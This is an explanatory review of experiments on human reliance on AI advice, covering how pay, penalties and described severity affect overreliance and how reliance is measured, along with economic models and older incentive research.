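# Real and hypothetical stakes in experiments on reliance on AI

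## What it means for a reliance experiment to have stakes

Reliance on AI means following the advice of an AI system when making a decision. In experiments on reliance, participants decide a series of cases, a real or simulated AI system gives advice on each one, and researchers record what the participants do. The stakes are whatever the participant or anyone else stands to gain or lose by the answers, which is usually very little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, and in 20 of them the participants were lay people. Many were crowd workers, who take on small paid jobs through online platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. Crowd workers typically earn a flat fee or a few cents for each correct answer. The results are nevertheless used in arguments about doctors, investors and the people who oversee AI systems, for whom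 a wrong answer can have serious consequences.

In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), for example, each Prolific worker read the symptoms of 120 fictitious patients and decided whether each had a common cold, influenza or dengue fever. After each decision, an AI tool gave its own diagnosis, and the worker could change the answer. Workers received £8.50 and expected a bonus of up to 50 pence for accuracy, or less than half a penny per patient. Everyone ultimately received the full bonus, so pay did not depend on accuracy.

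Now suppose a doctor uses the same tool on a patient who has come home from the tropics with a fever. Pay may be the smallest difference between the doctor and the crowd worker, since a salaried doctor earns no more for a correct diagnosis than for a wrong one. If the doctor is wrong, a real patient with dengue may go home untreated, and the doctor may have to answer for it to the family, the hospital or a court. The crowd worker is anonymous and harms nobody. The doctor has also trained for years, while the workers in the experiment rated their own medical expertise at 2.85 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. And the doctor may use the tool for months and learn where it fails, while the worker sees 120 patients in one sitting and never uses it again.

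Harm, blame and pay are stakes. Expertise and repetition tend to accompany high stakes but are not stakes themselves, so comparing crowd workers with practising doctors cannot separate their effects from those of stakes. Experts can take part in an experiment without stakes. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 professional veterinary radiologists read X-rays of dogs with the help of an AI tool, but the images came from past examinations, so no dog's treatment depended on the answers.

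### The judge-advisor design and its measures

Reliance is a behavior, while trust is an attitude that researchers mostly measure with questionnaires. A person can have one without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but concludes that the advice is still the best option available. Researchers studying reliance therefore have to observe decisions and establish what the participant would have decided without the AI system. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a participant who agrees with the advice followed it or would have made the same decision anyway.

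The judge-advisor design deals with this by having the participant (the "judge") answer alone, see the advice, and answer again. Psychologists first used it to study advice from other people, and it is now close to standard for AI. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments asked for a decision both before and after the advice. Some versions add checks. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants had to pick out the features that the AI's explanation highlighted before continuing, and they rated their confidence in both answers.

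The table below shows invented answers for one participant, who judges whether each of ten patients has influenza or a cold. Each estimate is the percentage chance that the patient has influenza. An estimate above 50 counts as a diagnosis of influenza, and one below 50 as a cold.

| Patient | True illness | First estimate | AI's estimate | Final estimate | Weight of advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
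| 1 | Influenza | 30 | 80 | 70 | 0.80 | Switched to right advice |
| 2 | Cold | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | Switched to right advice |
| 3 | Influenza | 40 | 90 | 40 | 0.00 | Kept a wrong answer |
| 4 | Cold | 70 | 10 | 55 | 0.25 | Kept a wrong answer |
| 5 | Influenza | 70 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | Switched to wrong advice |
| 6 | Cold | 20 | 70 | 30 | 0.20 | Kept a right answer |
| 7 | Cold | 40 | 80 | 40 | 0.00 | Kept a right answer |
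| 8 | Influenza | 60 | 80 | 70 | 0.50 | Both right from the start |
| 9 | Cold | 30 | 10 | 25 | 0.25 | Both right from the start |
| 10 | Influenza | 40 | 20 | 30 | 0.50 | Both wrong throughout |

The weight of advice measures how far a numerical estimate moves toward the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

For patient 1 this is (70 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.8. A value of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it fully, and 0.5 means they moved halfway towards it. The mean over the ten patients is 0.40. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) used the measure in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* for guesses at the number of people in a photograph. They excluded extreme values, as well as answers in which the first guess equalled the advice, because the denominator is then zero. The measure does not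 take into account whether the advice was good. The highest value in the table is for patient 5, where the participant gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one.

Overreliance means giving a wrong final answer because one followed wrong AI advice, as with patient 5. Underreliance means giving a wrong final answer even though the AI advice was right, as with patients 3 and 4. For patient 4, the participant moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, which was not enough to change the diagnosis.

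Schemmer and colleagues used these cases to define two rates, which many later experiments have adopted. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer when they were first wrong and the AI was right. This applies to patients 1 to 4, and the participant switched for two of them, so RAIR is 2/4 = 0.50. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer when they were first right and the AI was wrong. This applies to patients 5 to 7, and the participant kept their answer for two of them, so RSR is 2/3 = 0.67. A participant who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on both, while one who accepted all advice would have a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0.

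Definitions of overreliance differ on cases like patient 10, in which the participant and the AI made the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether the participant was relying on the AI or on their own judgement. An older method, used in ten of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance. By that count, the participant overrelied in two of the four cases with wrong advice (50 per cent) and underrelied in two of the six with right advice (33 per cent). If one counts only cases in which the participant and the AI initially disagreed, the participant overrelied in one of three (33 per cent) and underrelied in two of four (50 per cent). Overreliance is thus the bigger problem under the older count and the smaller one under the newer, so a report that higher pay reduced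 overreliance means little until one knows the denominator. A third terminology, rarer but confusing, counts switching to right advice as "beneficial over-reliance".

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to all case-by-case verdicts of this sort because advice can be worth following and still turn out wrong. They define the level of reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer, which is three of seven in the table, and compare it with what a rational decision-maker would do with the same information. They also measure errors by the payoff lost. Suppose that each correct diagnosis earns one point and that the symptoms contain enough information for a rational decision-maker to tell right advice from wrong. That decision-maker would follow the AI for patients 1 to 4 and score seven points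 on the seven disagreements. A rational decision-maker who could follow the AI only three times would score six. The participant, who also followed it three times, scored four. The participant therefore lost one point by following the AI too rarely and two by following it for the wrong patients.

This distinction is useful for an experiment on stakes because a payment that only made participants defer more often could recover the first point but not the other two. Those require a closer look at each patient or more medical knowledge, and a payment can encourage only the closer look. Guo and colleagues list poor motivation as one possible reason people fail to pick the right cases, and suggest better incentives as one remedy.

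RAIR has a further weakness when pay varies between groups, because pay can also change the first answers. Suppose a better-paid participant works harder from the start and gets patients 1 and 2 right alone, while everything else stays the same. Those two patients drop out of the calculation, because the person and the AI now agree on them. Only patients 3 and 4 remain, for whom the participant keeps a wrong answer, so RAIR falls from 0.50 to 0 even though the final diagnoses are unchanged. Anyone who compares RAIR between a low-paid and a high-paid group should therefore first check whether the groups differed in accuracy before they saw any advice.

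Asking for a first answer, as the judge-advisor design does, can itself change how much people rely on the AI. Fogliato and colleagues showed one group of radiologists the AI's findings together with the X-ray and made the other group commit to a provisional diagnosis first. This second group agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis. This matters for stakes because giving a first answer requires participants to do some of the work that an incentive is supposed to pay for. A crowd worker who would have copied the AI's answer to save time now saves less time by copying it. Judge-advisor experiments may therefore understate the effect pay would have where people see the advice immediately. The radiology study supports this only weakly, since both groups took about equally long, but radiologists doing their own job had less reason to hurry than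 crowd workers do.

### Kinds of stakes

Most of the pay schemes in the next table come from *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026), a review of what researchers wrote about payment in experiments on AI-assisted decisions. The example of described severity comes from *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), in which crowd workers diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures.

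| Kind of stakes | What depends on the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; the participant imagines the consequences | A volunteer says what they would do if an AI system advised surgery |
| Flat pay | Nothing, as long as the participant finishes | $2.50 for the whole task |
| Token bonus | A sum too small to repay the effort of checking the advice | 50 pence at most for 120 diagnoses |
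| Substantial bonus | A sum that can repay that effort | $5 on top of $1 for accuracy above 65 per cent |
| Possible loss | Money the participant can lose by a wrong answer | 5 cents gained if right, 2 cents lost if wrong |
| Described severity | Nothing real; the task's story has grave consequences | Johnson's disease is life-threatening and its treatment invasive |
| Real cost to oneself | The participant's own money, health or job | Someone with a fever lets a symptom checker decide whether to see a doctor |
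| Real cost to others | Another person's welfare | A doctor's patient goes home with the wrong diagnosis |

Researchers often call stakes hypothetical when the participant only imagines consequences and nothing depends on the answer. Stakes are consequential when the answer changes something that matters to the participant or to someone else. Flat pay counts as hypothetical, even though the money is real, because participants receive the same amount whatever they answer.

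Whether a bonus is token or substantial depends on the effort cost, which is the time and mental work of solving a case or checking the advice, expressed in the same units as the pay. Suppose a correct answer earns a bonus of 5 cents, and a minute of checking raises the chance of being right from 70 to 80 per cent. That minute earns the participant half a cent on average. The same bonus might be plenty if participants could spot a wrong answer at a glance. Readers of a published experiment therefore need to know how long a case took and how much checking helped, as well as the size of the bonus.

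The table does not rank the kinds of stakes by strength. A story about grave consequences may affect some people more than a few cents would, and a lost bonus may matter a lot to someone who lives on crowd work. One experiment can also combine kinds of stakes. Johnson's participants faced both a possible loss of money and a described severity, and both were greater in the higher-stakes group, so the comparison cannot show whether the money or the story made the difference.

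Stakes can affect behaviour only to the extent that participants know about them. Bogert and colleagues paid participants $1.50, plus a 50-cent bonus for the most accurate fifth. Participants knew there was a bonus but not how large it was, so they could not weigh the effort against the reward. Conversely, von Felten and colleagues, and also Johnson, paid everyone the full bonus regardless of performance, but participants learned this only afterwards, so the bonus appeared to depend on their performance while they worked.

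In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if they first told participants how answers would be scored and enough about the cases for a rational person to work out the best response. For example, whether it was a bad decision to carry an umbrella on a day that stayed dry depends on the forecast and on how much worse it is to get wet than to carry an umbrella unnecessarily. If researchers don't specify the scoring, each participant guesses at it, and the answers are no longer comparable. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions, but only ten of those 39 gave participants a fully defined problem in at least one condition.

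### What researchers have paid

The review by Kaur and colleagues is the best available evidence on ordinary practice. They began with 81 papers from an earlier survey, which covered work up to 2021, and then searched the proceedings of six conferences on human-computer interaction, crowdsourcing and the ethics of AI for papers up to November 2023. From the more than 160 candidates this produced, they kept the 97 that used crowd workers and tested people's performance or experience on a decision task with AI. They excluded studies that relied solely on students or a firm's own employees. The counts therefore cover only crowdsourced experiments, none of them from the last three years.

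Of the 97 papers, 83 mention base pay and 52 mention a bonus. Forty-seven mention both and five mention only a bonus, which leaves 36 that mention only base pay. (The review gives 41 for this last group, but that figure does not fit its other totals.) Eight papers do not mention pay. More than a third of the papers therefore give no sign that anything depended on the participants' answers.

Most researchers report the amount they paid without explaining how they chose it. A few cite the minimum wage or the platform's recommended rate, and some timed the task in a pilot study, including one that set the payment at $17 for about an hour's work. These reasons concern fair pay for participants' time, not whether a correct answer was worth the effort. Bonuses are meant to make it worth the effort, but Kaur and colleagues found hardly any discussion of their size. The bonus rules also vary. Some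 studies pay a fixed sum per correct answer, while others give a prize for passing a threshold, reduce the payment as the error grows, or base the bonus on one randomly chosen answer.

Thirty-six papers give a purpose for their incentives, most often to make the experiment more like real life. Only 12 discuss how the incentives may have affected the results, and some of these only concede that crowd workers are not the people who would use the system. Only five mention how the payment was explained to participants. In one of the five, the researchers promised $2 to at least the best-performing half of participants and then paid it to everyone. Other researchers may have explained the pay clearly without reporting it, but readers will often be unable to find out how much a correct answer was worth and whether participants understood this.

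The few experiments that deliberately varied the stakes have had mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an accuracy bonus neither raised accuracy nor reduced overreliance. Johnson found more overreliance when the stakes were higher. In their review, Kaur and colleagues mention one experiment in which rewards affected overreliance and another in which the amount at stake did not change trust.

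Stakes can affect the level of reliance or the difference in reliance between experimental conditions. The experiment by von Felten and colleagues compared two versions of the diagnostic tool, one trained on equal numbers of colds, influenza and dengue, the other on data in which dengue was heavily overrepresented. Average RAIR was 0.55 with the first and 0.12 with the second. If the researchers had offered £50 for accuracy instead of 50 pence, both figures might have risen or fallen together. The experiment would then mislead anyone who wanted to know how often people follow such a tool, but its finding that people use the balanced tool better would stand. Or the gap might have narrowed or vanished because better-paid participants noticed which of the dengue-heavy tool's advice was still useful, in which case the finding would hold only for experiments with low stakes. Or nothing might have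 changed. Most research on reliance is about gaps of this kind, between one display and another or between advice with and without an explanation. So when an experiment varies the stakes, readers need to check whether the change altered the level of reliance, the difference between conditions, or neither.

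## Predicting how stakes will change reliance

Johnson found more overreliance at higher stakes, and in *Human-AI Complementarity* an accuracy bonus made no difference. Both results go against the expectation that people take more care when more depends on the answer, and so catch more of an AI system's mistakes. A simple economic model shows when this expectation should hold, and checking the model's assumptions may help explain why it sometimes fails.

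### The acceptance threshold

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) devised the model in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, a paper about training AI systems to work well with people. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *When Thinking Pays Off* to explain overreliance. A person sees the AI's answer to a case and either accepts it or solves the case alone. A right answer earns a reward γ, and a wrong one costs a penalty β. Solving the case also has an effort cost λ, whether or not the answer turns out to be right, while accepting the AI's answer costs nothing. P_AI is the probability that the AI is right about this case, and P_H is the probability that the person would be right alone. On average, the two options are worth:

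- accepting: P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β
- solving: P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

A rational person accepts if the first is at least as large as the second. Collecting the terms gives P_AI × (γ + β) ≥ P_H × (γ + β) − λ, and dividing by γ + β gives the acceptance threshold:

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

The sum γ + β is how much better it is for the person to be right than wrong, so it measures the stakes. The fraction is how far the AI's accuracy can fall below the person's before ignoring the AI is worth the effort.

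Suppose a right answer earns 6 cents, a wrong one earns nothing, and solving a case takes effort worth 1 cent. The fraction is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points, so a person who would be right 85 per cent of the time should accept the advice of any AI that is right at least about 68 per cent of the time. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, accepting its advice earns 4.2 cents per case on average, while solving the case earns 5.1 cents minus 1 cent of effort, or 4.1 cents. Over 100 cases, a person who accepts the advice gives an average of 30 wrong answers instead of 15 but is still 10 cents better off. If a right answer earns $1, the fraction falls to 1/100, or one percentage point. Accepting the advice then earns 70 cents per case and solving earns 84 cents after effort, so the person should solve the cases instead.

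Token stakes can therefore produce overreliance even when people reason correctly. The person in the example knows exactly how good the AI is and still makes avoidable mistakes by following it. An observer who looks only at the answers will see poor judgement, and so will one who uses the benchmark of Guo and colleagues, because its rational decision-maker is not affected by effort. Holstein and colleagues conclude that better explanations and training cannot fully prevent overreliance as long as effort goes unrewarded, and they propose a bonus for solving cases alone.

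A pay rise affects reliance mainly when it crosses the point at which a person switches from accepting the AI's answer to solving the problem themselves. In the example, that point is about 6.7 cents, so a rise from 6 to 7 cents changes the decision but a rise from 7 cents to $1 does not. An experiment that compared 10 cents with $1 might therefore find no effect of stakes, even though stakes affect reliance at lower pay. In a real group, people differ in skill and in how much they mind the effort, so reliance should change more gradually as pay rises.

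The model also implies that when the AI is more accurate than the person, the person should accept its advice whatever the reward, so stakes make no difference. Under the model, higher stakes can make people follow the AI less often but never more often, and people never underrely on it. Johnson's result must therefore have some other cause.

One cent is a low estimate of the effort cost. Holstein and colleagues estimated that it takes 20 seconds to identify the object in a distorted photograph. For someone who could earn $12 an hour elsewhere, 20 seconds is worth almost 7 cents, which is more than the 6-cent reward. If they cared only about money, they would accept any advice, however bad.

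### When people can check the advice

A third option is to check the AI's answer and solve the case only if the check finds a mistake. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) include this option in the model in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on its cost and how many errors it finds. Suppose that in the example above a check costs half a cent and never flags a correct answer. When it finds an error, the person solves the case at the usual cost of 1 cent and is right 85 per cent of the time. The table shows average earnings per case in cents, after subtracting the cost of effort.

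| Reward for a right answer | Accept | Solve alone | Check, finding 80% of errors | Check, finding 10% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 6 cents | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| $1 | 70.0 | 84.0 | 89.7 | 72.0 |

With 2 cents at stake, everyone should accept the advice unchecked. At 6 cents, people who are good at checking should check, which cuts their wrong answers from 30 per cent to about 10 per cent, while people who are bad at it should still accept the advice unchecked. At $1, the good checkers should still check, but the bad ones should solve every case without the AI. Higher stakes reduce overreliance in both groups, but only the good checkers still benefit from the AI's right answers.

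Huang and colleagues show that the best choice tends to switch abruptly from one option to another, so a small difference in skill can produce a large difference in behaviour. Higher rewards can lead people who used to work alone to start using the AI, provided they check its advice well enough, so reliance can rise with the stakes without people becoming more careless. Under a tight time limit, however, people who have no time to solve or check a case must accept the advice whatever the stakes.

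Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long people should check an AI's draft. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to fix, but 600 minutes to fix if it is missed. Checking is worthwhile if the AI errs in more than 5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85 per cent of drafts. If a missed error takes only 60 minutes to fix, the threshold rises to 5 / (60 − 10) = 10 per cent. With an AI that errs in 5 per cent of drafts, a rational person would check each draft for about nine minutes at the higher stakes and not at all at the lower.

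Researchers can easily mistake the effect of low stakes for too much trust in AI. Lijo cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants used AI for a task it handled badly. They finished faster than consultants without AI and were more often wrong. Perhaps they thought the AI was better than it was, or they knew its weaknesses but saw little reason to check its answers in an experiment. To find out, researchers would have to vary the stakes or tell participants how often the AI fails at the task.

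### Overreliance as a choice

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) make a psychological version of this argument in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people choose to overrely on AI, often without being aware of it, when the time and mental effort needed to solve a case or check the advice outweigh the benefits. Other researchers had attributed overreliance to cognitive biases that people can hardly avoid. The benefits include enjoyment and a sense of accomplishment as well as money. The choice depends on how large the effort and benefits seem to the person, so two people with the same pay may choose differently.

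The researchers used mazes to test how effort affects overreliance. Prolific workers had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time suggested one. Among workers who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was higher in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Other workers also saw the AI's path highlighted, so they could spot where a wrong path went through a wall. This reduced overreliance in large mazes, where it saved the most effort, but not in small or medium ones. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right") worked less well than highlighting it. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.

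In another of the five studies, participants could give up part of a 100-credit reward to see the AI's path as well as its suggestion. They were willing to give up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for one described in words. People thus value an explanation more when it saves them more work.

The comparison between small and larger mazes is the weakest part of this evidence, because people also make more mistakes in larger mazes. In the acceptance threshold, P_H falls as λ rises, and either change makes accepting the advice more attractive. The comparison between kinds of explanation is less confounded, since the mazes and the AI's suggestions were the same. On the benefit side, a higher bonus per maze also reduced overreliance.

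In the studies without a bonus, participants received $4 whatever they answered. If only money counted, γ and β would have been zero and nobody would have made an effort, yet participants rejected wrong suggestions that were easy to spot. So γ and β must include other things, such as pride in doing the task well and perhaps fear of not being paid. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) had workers on Mechanical Turk look for 20 spelling mistakes in an article. Some were guaranteed their flat fee if they found at least one, and these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average than workers without the guarantee. Crowd workers on flat pay may therefore believe that their pay depends on their answers even when it doesn't.

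Vasconcelos and colleagues are unsure whether their results apply to high-stakes decisions, partly because people may weigh gains and losses differently. In the acceptance threshold, a 5-cent penalty has the same effect as a 5-cent reward. If people mind losses more than they value equal gains, as psychologists usually find, the penalty should reduce overreliance more than the reward does.

### Tasks in which effort pays

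Higher stakes can improve answers only on tasks where more effort improves them, which Ho and colleagues call effort-responsive tasks. They offered a $1 bonus for good work, on top of 50 cents of base pay, in four tasks without AI advice. In proofreading, workers offered the bonus found 1.3 more spelling mistakes on average. The bonus also helped workers judge whether two pictures were identical. It had at most a small effect on transcribing handwriting and none on transcribing short recordings of speakers with heavy accents.

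These results are consistent with how strongly extra time was associated with better work among workers who were not offered a bonus. Each additional minute of proofreading was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, and each additional minute on the pictures with 0.17 more right answers. In the other two tasks, slower workers did no better. Workers had little room to improve on the handwriting, where they already got 95 per cent of the words right. They got only 75 per cent right on the recordings, where they were probably limited by their ability to understand the speakers. As Ho and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that effort-responsiveness makes bonuses work. Conscientious workers may be both slower and more accurate, and the comparison covers only four tasks.

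The bonus must also be large enough. In a proofreading task, a 5-cent bonus had little or no effect, and raising the bonus from 50 cents to $1 added little. Ho and colleagues suspect that this pattern explains some earlier null results, including one from a study whose smallest bonus was already four times the base pay. Workers also respond differently to bonuses. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a finding by Yin and Chen that bonuses improved the work of moderately engaged workers but not of the most or least engaged. This fits the idea that only people near the threshold respond to pay.

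Ho and colleagues recommend running a small pilot with flat pay and plotting the time workers spend against the quality of their work. For an experiment on reliance, it makes sense to do this separately for solving cases and for checking advice, since the two can differ. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but may take only moments to check when the AI's path is highlighted. Lay people asked to diagnose dengue may be unable to do either well, however much they are paid.

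### Wrong beliefs and other motives

The acceptance threshold uses the true values of P_AI and P_H, but people act on their beliefs about them. Suppose someone is right 60 per cent of the time but believes it is 85 per cent, the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, and the effort cost is again 1 cent. At a reward of 6 cents, saving effort matters enough that this person accepts any advice they expect to be right at least 68 per cent of the time, so they follow the AI and are right 75 per cent of the time. At $1 they require 84 per cent, so they solve the cases alone and their accuracy drops to 60 per cent. Higher pay only helps people choose the better option if they know which one it is. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with money at stake overrode AI advice more often and became more accurate, so overriding was mostly the right choice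 in that experiment.

People may also be unable to tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with the help of an AI. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but correcting this would have gained them little. They lost far more by misjudging when to follow it. The benchmark for this comparison in effect used information no participant had, namely whether the AI was right on each question, but a more modest benchmark led to the same conclusion. If participants cannot tell which advice is bad, higher stakes may make them spend longer on each question without choosing any better.

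A dislike of algorithms, or a wish to stay in control, can be treated as an extra cost of accepting advice. Suppose someone would give up 3 cents per case to avoid following an AI's advice, and the effort of deciding for themselves costs them 1 cent. If a correct answer earns 6 cents, they would follow the AI only if it were about 33 percentage points more accurate than they are. At $1, two points would be enough. Higher stakes would then reduce underreliance by making people follow the AI more. But if people are more reluctant to hand over a decision when more depends on it, the extra cost grows with the stakes, and this effect may disappear or reverse.

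Blame does not become less important as the stakes rise. Suppose a doctor would misdiagnose 15 per cent of patients alone and 30 per cent by following the AI. The doctor loses 10 points of reputation for a mistake made alone, but only 4 for one made by following the AI. Leaving effort aside, the doctor loses an average of 1.5 points per patient by deciding alone and 1.2 by following the AI, so following it is better for the doctor's reputation. Multiplying both penalties by a hundred would not change that. A hospital that blamed doctors more for mistakes made by following the AI than for mistakes made alone would push them towards deciding alone.

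The table sets out what each of these channels predicts. The rows on pressure, blame, control and overconfidence are deductions and not experimental findings.

| Channel | Predicted effect of higher stakes | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Solving becomes worth the effort | Less following where people do better alone, no change where the AI is better | More time per case, and a larger effect where solving takes moderate effort than where it takes almost none |
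| Checking becomes worth the effort | Less following of wrong advice, little change for right advice | More time spent on the AI's explanation, and a smaller effect if participants cannot check it |
| Pressure and anxiety | More following of right and wrong advice, because people think less clearly or trust themselves less | Less accurate or less confident answers before any advice |
| Wish to shift blame | More following if the AI's advice is an excuse, less if following it is itself blameworthy | An effect when participants must justify their answers to others, but not when answers are private and pay is the same |
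| Wish to keep control | More following if control is worth a fixed amount, less if its value rises with the stakes | Participants give up money to decide for themselves, and the sum does or does not grow with the stakes |
| Overconfidence | Less following of right and wrong advice | Participants overestimate their own accuracy, and the effect shrinks once they learn their true score |
| Inability to tell good advice from bad | No change, or a similar change for right and wrong advice | More time per case but no better choice of which advice to follow |

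Several channels can operate at once and cancel each other out, and some would change reliance in the same direction. If participants follow more advice at higher stakes, they may be anxious, or they may want an excuse in case they are wrong. To tell the channels apart, a researcher has to report how often people follow right and wrong advice separately, record how long they take, and ask how accurate they think they and the AI are. It also helps to measure how well people do without advice at each level of stakes. A separate group that never sees the AI is safer for this, because asking participants to answer before they see the advice can itself change how much they rely on it.

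## What real payment changes in experiments without AI

Economists and psychologists debated whether to pay participants for good answers long before anyone ran experiments on AI advice. They have also run far more experiments that vary the pay, including some that paid a month's income for a right answer.

### The dispute over payment

The economists' position goes back to Vernon Smith's idea of induced value. To test a theory about buyers and sellers, a researcher has to know what each of them wants, and Smith proposed creating those wants with money. A participant who can resell a token to the researcher for $5 should be willing to pay anything up to $5 for it. This works only if participants' earnings depend on what they do and outweigh the effort and boredom of the task. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) quotes a 1976 passage in which Smith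 accepted that role play without money can be enough in simple tasks. But he warned that imaginary profits were likely to be "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs".

Hertwig and Ortmann (2001), in *Experimental practices in economics*, add some practical reasons for paying participants. Money is easy to measure, and nearly everyone still wants more of it at the end of an experiment, whereas they may have had enough of a reward such as chocolate cake. Paying for performance also shows participants that the researcher wants their best answer. Economists came to treat payment as compulsory. Camerer and Hogarth searched the *American Economic Review* from 1970 to 1997 and found no experiment without performance pay.

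Psychologists reply that volunteers already try hard, and that trying harder won't help participants apply a principle they don't know, such as Bayes' rule. Some also fear that pay reduces interest in the task, although Hertwig and Ortmann describe two reviews of the evidence that reached opposite conclusions. Pay also tends to make answers more uniform, which psychologists don't always want. *Different perspectives of human behavior entail different experimental practices* (2001) argues that differences between individuals are valuable data. Few researchers can afford to put large sums at stake, and Kahneman and Tversky argued in 1979 that hypothetical questions can be informative about decisions involving such sums. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* contrasts this claim with later evidence from real payments.

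Hertwig and Ortmann found that 48 of 186 suitable studies published in a leading decision-making journal from 1988 to 1997 paid participants for performance. Only ten of those 48 tested whether the payment made a difference. They recommend running experiments both with and without performance pay. Camerer and Hogarth would require both versions only where earlier results for the task are mixed.

### What 74 studies found

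Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies that varied performance pay. The most common result was no change in average performance. Pay helped most in judgement and decision tasks. By Hertwig and Ortmann's count, it improved performance in 15 of the 28 studies of these tasks, made no difference in five and worsened it in eight. Introducing performance pay changed behaviour more often than increasing existing pay did. Camerer and Hogarth mostly reviewed studies they happened to know, and they counted results instead of pooling them, so some null results may hide small effects.

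They explain the pattern by what they call cognitive capital, meaning the know-how a participant brings to the task. Effort helps only if the participant has the right know-how and room to improve. In a study by Libby and Lipe, participants read a list of 28 checks that an accountant might look for in a firm. Those paid for each correct item later recalled an average of 12.0 checks, compared with 9.8 for those on a flat fee. When they only had to recognise the checks on a new list, the gap was much smaller, at 16.3 against 15.8. In another study, on mental arithmetic, participants' pupils widened more when more money was at stake, a sign of greater effort, but the participants gave no more right answers. They were already right 88 per cent of the time at low pay.

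In two studies described by Hertwig and Ortmann, participants could buy information before answering, which is closer to deciding whether to check an AI's advice. In the first, by Van Wallendael and Guignard, people playing for real money bought less information when it cost more, while people playing for hypothetical points largely ignored its price. In the second, by Van Wallendael alone, participants judging the guilt of suspects in fictional crimes bought too much information whether the costs were real or hypothetical. The real prize was only $10 for the best of ten participants, which may have been too little to change their behavior.

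Pay often makes answers less scattered, even when it does not change the average. In one experiment, participants stated how much a $3 ticket was worth to them. When the penalty for misstating this value by a dollar rose from 1 cent to 20 cents, the average stayed about the same but the standard deviation halved. Camerer and Hogarth suspect that pay mainly removes extreme answers given by people who are not thinking.

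In a reliance experiment, greater attention could look like better judgement. If attentive participants follow 30 per cent of wrong advice, and a fifth of the sample clicks at random between two answers and so follows 50 per cent, the whole sample follows 34 per cent. A bonus that made the random clickers as attentive as everyone else would reduce this to 30 per cent, even though the participants who were already attentive had not become better at spotting mistakes.

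### Real and hypothetical gambles

Pay can also change what people say they prefer. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) gave participants ten choices between two lotteries. The safer lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid $3.85 or 10 cents. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher amount rose from 10 per cent in the first choice to 100 per cent in the last. The safer lottery pays more on average up to 40 per cent ($1.76 against $1.60), and the riskier one does from 50 per cent ($1.98 against $1.80). Anyone who cares only about average earnings should therefore switch at 50 per cent, and people who switch later are risk-averse.

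Most participants were risk-averse even with these small amounts, and whether the money was real made no significant difference. Holt and Laury then multiplied the payoffs by 20, 50 or 90, raising the largest prizes to several hundred dollars. Choices hardly changed when the money was hypothetical, but participants became much more risk-averse when it was real. This is an example of hypothetical bias, a systematic difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the stakes are real. A researcher who had tried only small real payments and large hypothetical ones would have concluded that stakes don't matter.

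Most participants had faced the low payoffs first, then the high hypothetical ones and then the high real ones, so practice or fatigue could have contributed to the difference. Holt and Laury therefore ran a new experiment in 2005 without this fixed order and found the same pattern.

Later comparisons at ordinary stakes have mostly found smaller differences. Among students and professional investors who did several risk tasks, either for flat pay or for pay that depended on their choices, 10 of 12 comparisons showed no systematic difference. The exceptions came from Holt and Laury's task, in which real incentives made both groups slightly more risk-averse. There is less evidence on choices over time. In a Swedish study that Camerer and Hogarth review, students chose between a smaller payment in three months and a larger one in fifteen, and also put a price on each. With hypothetical money,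 29 per cent contradicted themselves by pricing the rejected payment higher. With a one-in-ten chance of getting the payment they chose, 19 per cent did, but the difference could be due to chance.

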